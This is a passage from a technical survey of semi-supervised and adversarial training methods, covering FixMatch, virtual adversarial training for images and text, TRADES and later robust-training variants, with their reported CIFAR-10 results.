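By 2020, methods that distort images heavily had overtaken VAT. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined heavy distortion with pseudo-labels. For an unlabelled image $u$, it works as follows.

1. Flip the image at random or shift it by up to 12.5%, and compute the output distribution $q$.
2. If the largest probability in $q$ is below 0.95, ignore the image in this update.
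3. Otherwise, take the most likely class $\hat y$ as the label.
4. Distort the original image heavily, for example by changing its colours and geometry and masking part of it, and train the network to predict $\hat y$ for the result.

If $\mathcal{A}(u)$ is the heavily distorted image, the loss for $u$ is

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\max_k q_k \ge 0.95\big]\cdot\big(-\log p_{\hat y}(\mathcal{A}(u))\big)$$

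If the network gives an image a probability of 0.97 for dog and 0.03 for cat, FixMatch trains it to give the distorted version a probability of 1 for dog. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, FixMatch leaves the image out of training until the network is more confident, whereas VAT trains the network's prediction for the perturbed image towards 0.7 and 0.3. FixMatch's hard labels encourage confident predictions, so it needs no separate entropy term.

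Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), a slightly earlier method, also uses heavy distortion and skips uncertain images. It sharpens the output distribution, moving a probability of 0.97 closer to 1, instead of converting the output to a single class.

Sohn and colleagues reran the main competing methods in their own code but did not rerun VAT. The table compares their CIFAR-10 error rates with those of Oliver and colleagues, all with 4,000 labels.

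| Method | Oliver and colleagues | Sohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 16.09% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 14.01% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 9.19% |
| VAT | 13.86% | |
| VAT with the entropy term | 13.13% | |
| UDA | | 4.88% |
| FixMatch | | 4.26% |

The gap between 13.13% and 4.26% overstates the advantage of FixMatch, because the newer training setup also helped older methods. Mean Teacher's error fell by 6.7 points between the two studies. If VAT with the entropy term had improved as much, its error would have been about 6.5%, still half as high again as that of FixMatch. With only 40 labels, four per class, one version of FixMatch had an average error of 11.39%, lower than VAT's best in the 2018 comparison with a hundred times as many labels. (That average varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 3.35 points.)

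The likely reason is that heavy distortions connect images that are far apart in pixel space. Rotating a photograph of a dog or changing its colours can alter nearly every pixel by a large amount, but the photograph still shows a dog. An additive VAT perturbation of that size would destroy the image. Sohn and colleagues note that heavily distorted images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution and that earlier work had found this beneficial. Miyato and colleagues, by contrast, had attributed VAT's loss of accuracy at large $\varepsilon$ to smoothing over unnatural images. Evidently, smoothing over unnatural images does not reduce accuracy if the images still show their class.

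FixMatch requires knowing which distortions preserve the class. This is easy for photographs but harder for many other kinds of data, and VAT does not need this knowledge. Sohn and colleagues themselves suggest that adversarial perturbations, which do not depend on the type of data, could replace heavy augmentation.

### Text and language models

Words are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore perturbed the words' embedding vectors, with a single L2 budget for the whole document. The method then penalises the change in the predicted class distribution, as it does for images.

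Because the network learns its word embeddings, it could lower the penalty by making them larger, without becoming smoother in any useful sense. A perturbation of length 0.1 is a tenth the size of a vector of length 1, but only a hundredth the size of a vector of length 10. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs.

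On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, VAT reduced the test error from 7.39% to 5.91%, while adversarial training with labels reduced it to 6.21%. "Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" presents the method as a regulariser and not as a defence against someone who edits the text, because a perturbed embedding generally matches no actual word.

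Later researchers applied the idea to pretrained language models, which can overfit when a task has little training data. SMART, which Jiang, He and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises changes in the output under small perturbations of the embeddings during fine-tuning. For classification, the penalty is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the clean and perturbed outputs. SMART also penalises updates that move the model's predictions far from those of the previous version, so any gain from SMART cannot be attributed to the VAT-like term alone.

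ALUM (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar penalty during pretraining as well. There the model predicts hidden words from their context, so the penalty applies to its distribution over possible words. Liu and colleagues reported that this improved both accuracy on ordinary test data and resistance to adversarial test sets, whereas label-based adversarial training of image classifiers often improves resistance but lowers ordinary accuracy.

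### One term among several

VAT is still in use in 2026, mostly as one part of a larger method and often for data where nobody has a reliable list of harmless distortions. One use is domain adaptation, where a model has labels for one source of data and only unlabelled examples from another. The 2018 method DIRT-T combined VAT with an entropy term for this purpose.

Ott and Mutschler (2026), in *CPDA*, adapt classifiers of time series, such as phone accelerometer readings that show whether someone is walking or sitting. The labels come from one user and the unlabelled readings from another. Their loss has four terms:

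$$L_{\mathrm{class}} + 1.0\, L_{\mathrm{align}} + 0.05\, L_{\mathrm{info}} + 0.1\, L_{\mathrm{VAT}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled user's data. The second aligns the representations of each activity across the two users, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the second user. The third encourages confident predictions but discourages assigning everything to one class. The VAT term smooths the predictions around both users' data, which should limit the damage from wrong provisional labels. Ott and Mutschler apply the VAT term at full weight from the start, but phase in the third term over 1,000 updates because early predictions are unreliable.

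On HHAR, an accelerometer dataset with nine users, a convolutional network trained this way averaged 81.8% accuracy on the second user. DIRT-T reached 80.1%, and CDAN, which does not use VAT, reached 79.9%. A network trained only on the first user's labels averaged 63.9%, and one trained on the second user's labels averaged 98.7%, so Ott and Mutschler's method closed slightly more than half of the gap. These results provide little evidence about VAT itself, because the three methods differ in many other ways. Ott and Mutschler's search over VAT weights does not isolate its effect either, because it covered weights from 0.01 to 0.25 but not zero.

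*Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* comes closer to isolating the effect of virtual adversarial training on accuracy. The task is to identify which of 11 schemes a radio signal uses to encode information. In the hardest test, the classifier has one labelled example per scheme at each of 20 noise levels, or 220 in all.

Before using these labels, the network learns from unlabelled signals by matching two altered versions of each signal and distinguishing them from other signals. One version simulates physical effects such as a phase rotation or a frequency shift. The other adds a virtual adversarial perturbation. The network has no class probabilities at this stage, so the perturbation maximises the change in a distribution computed from the signal's similarity to other signals. Random noise would be a poor substitute because each signal has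 256 values, and at most about 1.2% of random directions have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with the most sensitive direction.

The complete method reached 43.8% accuracy, 6.3 points more than the best earlier method. Removing the component that contains the virtual adversarial step lowered accuracy to 34.9%, and the paper attributes the whole 8.9-point drop to that step. But the component also appears to include a loss that keeps the representation of the perturbed signal close to that of the clean one. Removing only this loss lowered accuracy to 38.4%, which leaves about 3.5 points for the perturbation itself.

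Even that estimate is uncertain, because accuracy varies erratically between similar settings. With consistency loss weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it was 41.8%, 43.8% and 41.0%. Two power iterations lowered accuracy to 41.7% and five to 40.8%, which the paper attributes to stronger perturbations pushing signals across class boundaries. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered accuracy, to 41.0%, which fits that explanation. But all these drops are about as large as the unexplained differences between weights, so these effects are uncertain too.

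## From virtual adversarial training to robust training with output consistency

Virtual adversarial training makes a model's output change less when its input changes slightly, which sounds like resistance to attack. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, gives a condition under which smoothness does guarantee resistance. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Suppose that within a distance $r$ of the image, the gap between the true class's logit and any other changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then no perturbation with

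$$\|\delta\|_2 < \min(r,\; \gamma/L)$$

can change a correct prediction. With a margin of 3 and $L = 2$, the image is safe up to a distance of 1.5, provided the limit on $L$ holds that far out.

Smoothness therefore protects an image only in proportion to its margin, and it has to hold in every direction. Khazem acknowledges that a small KL divergence on sampled perturbations does not ensure smoothness in every direction. His method smooths the output under random noise and blur, and he presents it as a way to handle corrupted images, not attacks.

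### The 2017 robustness test

Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without. They generated virtual adversarial examples from each network and tested both networks on both sets. At perturbation sizes where people could barely identify the images, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes than the other on either set.

This evaluation doesn't show whether VAT resists strong attacks, because every perturbation came from the method VAT trains on. That method uses a single gradient taken very close to the clean image, and networks trained on single-step attacks can resist those attacks while their accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. The method is also a weak attack for its perturbation size, because its random start can push an image away from the decision boundary. Miyato and colleagues did not test iterative attacks or attacks that used the true label.

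The later tests under iterative attacks used modified versions of VAT. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac et al., 2019) adapted VAT as a baseline for its own method and tested the networks with a 20-step attack at 8/255. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) found that a VAT-like penalty on unlabelled images brought only minor gains under a gradient attack.

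Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES in 2019, also trained a CIFAR-10 network to give similar outputs on clean images and on copies with Gaussian noise. The network classified 94.6% of clean images correctly but only 0.15% under 20-step PGD, so smoothing the output under random noise gave essentially no protection.

### Splitting the robust error

TRADES starts from a simple observation about how an attack succeeds. Robust error is the share of images for which some allowed perturbation, including no perturbation at all, produces a wrong answer. Either the model already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right and a perturbation pushes it across the decision boundary. No image can fall into both groups, so

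$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The table applies this to Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on the 0-to-1 scale. Each boundary error is the robust error minus the clean error. The weight $\beta$ is from the TRADES loss below.

| Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency under random noise | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
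| Adversarial only | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| Clean loss plus labelled adversarial loss | 14.8% | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Compared with adversarial-only training, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ accepted 2.4 points more clean error and removed 12 points of boundary error.

Neither error has a useful gradient, because each one counts mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived a bound that training can minimise. Take two classes and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction. An image contributes to the boundary error only if some allowed $x'$ has a score of the opposite sign, so

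$$\text{boundary error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathbb{1}\{f(x)f(x') \le 0\}\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss in base 2, that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. Dividing by $\lambda > 0$ doesn't change any signs. The first inequality drops the label, so the bound also counts misclassified images near the boundary.

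Zhang and colleagues proved that no better bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. The proof covers two classes. For more classes, they replaced $\phi$ with a divergence between output distributions, which gives the loss used in practice:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

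with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A model that gives every image the same output would reduce the second term to zero, so only the first term makes the model accurate.

### Comparing TRADES with VAT

The TRADES loss has the same form as the VAT objective, and Khazem describes it as an extension of VAT to adversarial robustness. The two methods' settings for CIFAR-10 differ in almost every other respect.

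| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L2 | L-infinity |
| Search for the perturbation | One power iteration | 10 PGD steps |
| Budget | Length 10, on whitened images | 0.031 per pixel value |
| Clean output in the penalty | Held constant | Free to change |
| Weight of the penalty | 1 | 6 |

The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and then takes steps of 0.007. Its first step is close to a power iteration but keeps only the sign of each gradient component. Later steps compute the gradient further from the clean image, where VAT's quadratic approximation may no longer hold.

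More steps don't necessarily correct the direction. In the two-input logistic model with $p = 0.9$ and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, if the noise raises the logit, every later step raises it further. The search then ends with a divergence of 0.018, although the divergence at the opposite corner of the budget is 0.027.

The number of attack steps appears to matter most. Zhang and colleagues first tried a loss that adds a labelled adversarial term to the clean loss, using a one-step attack, and the network had no defence against PGD. With 10 steps, the same kind of loss gave 45.9% robust accuracy.

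The weight matters too, but less than the quality of the attack. These are the TRADES results for ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

With a weight of 0.1 instead of VAT's usual 1, the penalty still gave 26.5% when the perturbation was computed with 10 PGD steps. VAT's weight therefore does not by itself explain a lack of robustness.

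Holding the clean output constant, as VAT does, seems to improve clean accuracy with little effect on robustness. Waseda and colleagues tested this in a modified version of TRADES with separate normalisation layers for clean images and an additional loss on adversarial ones. Holding the clean output constant raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 85.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.0% to 48.6%.

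The norm and the budget are harder to judge, because no experiment here varies them alone. A change of 0.031 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.72, so a network that resisted every L2 perturbation up to that length would also resist the L-infinity attack. VAT's whitened budget has no simple equivalent on this scale, but it was probably large enough, because it distorted images badly. The more likely weakness is that one power iteration finds only one damaging direction, using information from very near the clean image.

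TRADES itself has remained reasonably robust under stronger attacks. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.4%. When Waseda and colleagues retrained a WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES, it scored 51.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.3% for adversarial-only training. PGD had therefore overestimated the robustness of TRADES by several points, but the method kept most of its advantage.

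### Robust training with unlabelled images

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the divergence term needs no label, so it can be averaged over unlabelled images. In 2019, researchers found that these images improve robustness much more than they improve ordinary accuracy. The most successful methods also gave the images provisional labels.

Carmon and colleagues called their version robust self-training:

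1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use a classifier's scores to select 50,000 more images for each class from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came.
3. Treat the predicted classes as labels, and train a robust network on all 550,000 images.

This raised robust accuracy by more than 5 points over the best earlier results. A version trained with random noise, which allows a mathematical guarantee for each prediction, raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points over the same training without the extra images. As a control, Carmon and colleagues used the extra images in ordinary self-training. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points but the network had no adversarial robustness, so the images improved robustness only when combined with robust training.

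Alayrac and colleagues instead removed labels from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding the remaining images without labels to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same images with their labels. They set aside another 10,000 labelled images for validation, so the experiment used 14,000 labels in total.

The extra images have to resemble the original ones. Most of the Tiny Images collection shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the selection gets worse as it grows. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) selected a new set of 500,000 images and reached 90.7% clean and 59.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. The robust accuracy was 0.7 points higher than with Carmon and colleagues' selection. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images had added 1.8 points.

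### Objections to the consistency term

Because TRADES removes the label from the bound, it pulls the clean and adversarial outputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong, a common criticism that *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats. To address this, MART multiplies the divergence by $1 - p_y(x)$, so that it counts most for images the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. MART also trains on adversarial examples with their true labels, which can correct wrong predictions.

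Waseda and colleagues' reruns suggest that MART's benefit depends on the dataset. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with MART scored 47.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly below TRADES at 48.5%. MART scored higher than TRADES on CIFAR-100 (26.0% against 23.6%), and the difference was larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet (59.9% against 54.0%).

*THAT* (2021) raises a different problem. It argues that, on datasets with many classes, the classes with almost no probability dominate the divergence even though they hardly matter for the prediction. It compares the network's internal features instead.

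TRADES lets the clean output change, so training can lower the penalty by moving that output towards the adversarial one. Waseda and colleagues found that this movement conflicts strongly with classification. In TRADES, the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss opposed each other in many layers. This is a reason to hold the clean output fixed in the penalty, as VAT already did.

Their measurements also show that more consistent features don't always make a model more robust, since the features must still distinguish the classes well. A simple penalty on differences between clean and adversarial features produced an average cosine similarity of 0.9985 between the two, the highest of any method they compared, but a ResNet-18 trained with that penalty scored 46.5% under AutoAttack. Their complete method had a similarity of only 0.945 and scored 49.0%, with clean accuracy about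 five points higher.

### RegMix

Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, change which outputs the penalty compares. They build on FGSM-PGK, a fast method that starts from a perturbation guided by earlier epochs and then improves it with gradients. FGSM-PGK penalises the squared distance between the outputs at the starting perturbation, $p_0$, and at the final one, $p_1$. RegMix replaces this distance with divergences in both directions and adds the clean output $p$:

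$$a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|p_0) + b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|p_1) + c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|p)$$

On CIFAR-10, the weights are $a = 50$, $b = 20$ and $c = 20$. Liu and Ojha argue that a squared distance treats the two outputs as equally important, while separate weights make it possible to favour one direction during training.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
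| PGD training | 82.7% | 53.4% | 48.9% |
| FGSM-PGK | 81.6% | 56.1% | 49.5% |
| RegMix without the clean term | 81.4% | 56.9% | 49.7% |
| RegMix | 80.1% | 57.5% | 49.9% |

The gain over FGSM-PGK shrinks from 1.4 points under PGD to 0.35 under AutoAttack. Liu and Ojha introduced the clean term to improve generalisation, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1. They don't report variation between runs, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

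RegMix's clearest benefit is stability on the larger WideResNet-34-10. Under AutoAttack, FGSM-PGK fell from 52.4% at its best checkpoint to 40.3% at the end of training, while RegMix finished at 53.0%. Liu and Ojha also claim that RegMix better resists larger perturbations, but at 16/255 on this network it scored 34.6% under AutoAttack and FGSM-PGK scored 34.8%. The weights also need retuning, since CIFAR-100 required $a = 1200$ and $b = c = 700$. For comparison, Pan's reset method reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

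### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Much larger networks and more data give far higher scores. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The best of the ten, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 70.7% at 8/255, though models outside this sample may score higher. Its developers trained it with the TRADES loss, which includes the consistency term, on images generated by a diffusion model, a newer source of extra data.

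*VanillaBench* (2026) gives a range of only 27% to 64% for its robust CIFAR-10 models, so its selection leaves out at least one stronger model. More usefully, it found that no robust model matched the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, with gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points in the direct comparisons.

Consistency terms are also common among networks trained without extra images. The most robust entry in Waseda and colleagues' list of WideResNet-34-10 results combines TRADES with perturbed and randomised weights, and reaches 57.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.1% on clean images. The next, at 55.6% under AutoAttack, builds on adversarial-only training, so a strong result doesn't require a consistency term. Their own method, with averaged weights, is less robust at 54.0% but reaches 90.1% on clean images. Many of the figures come from the original papers, so small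 differences may reflect the training setup.
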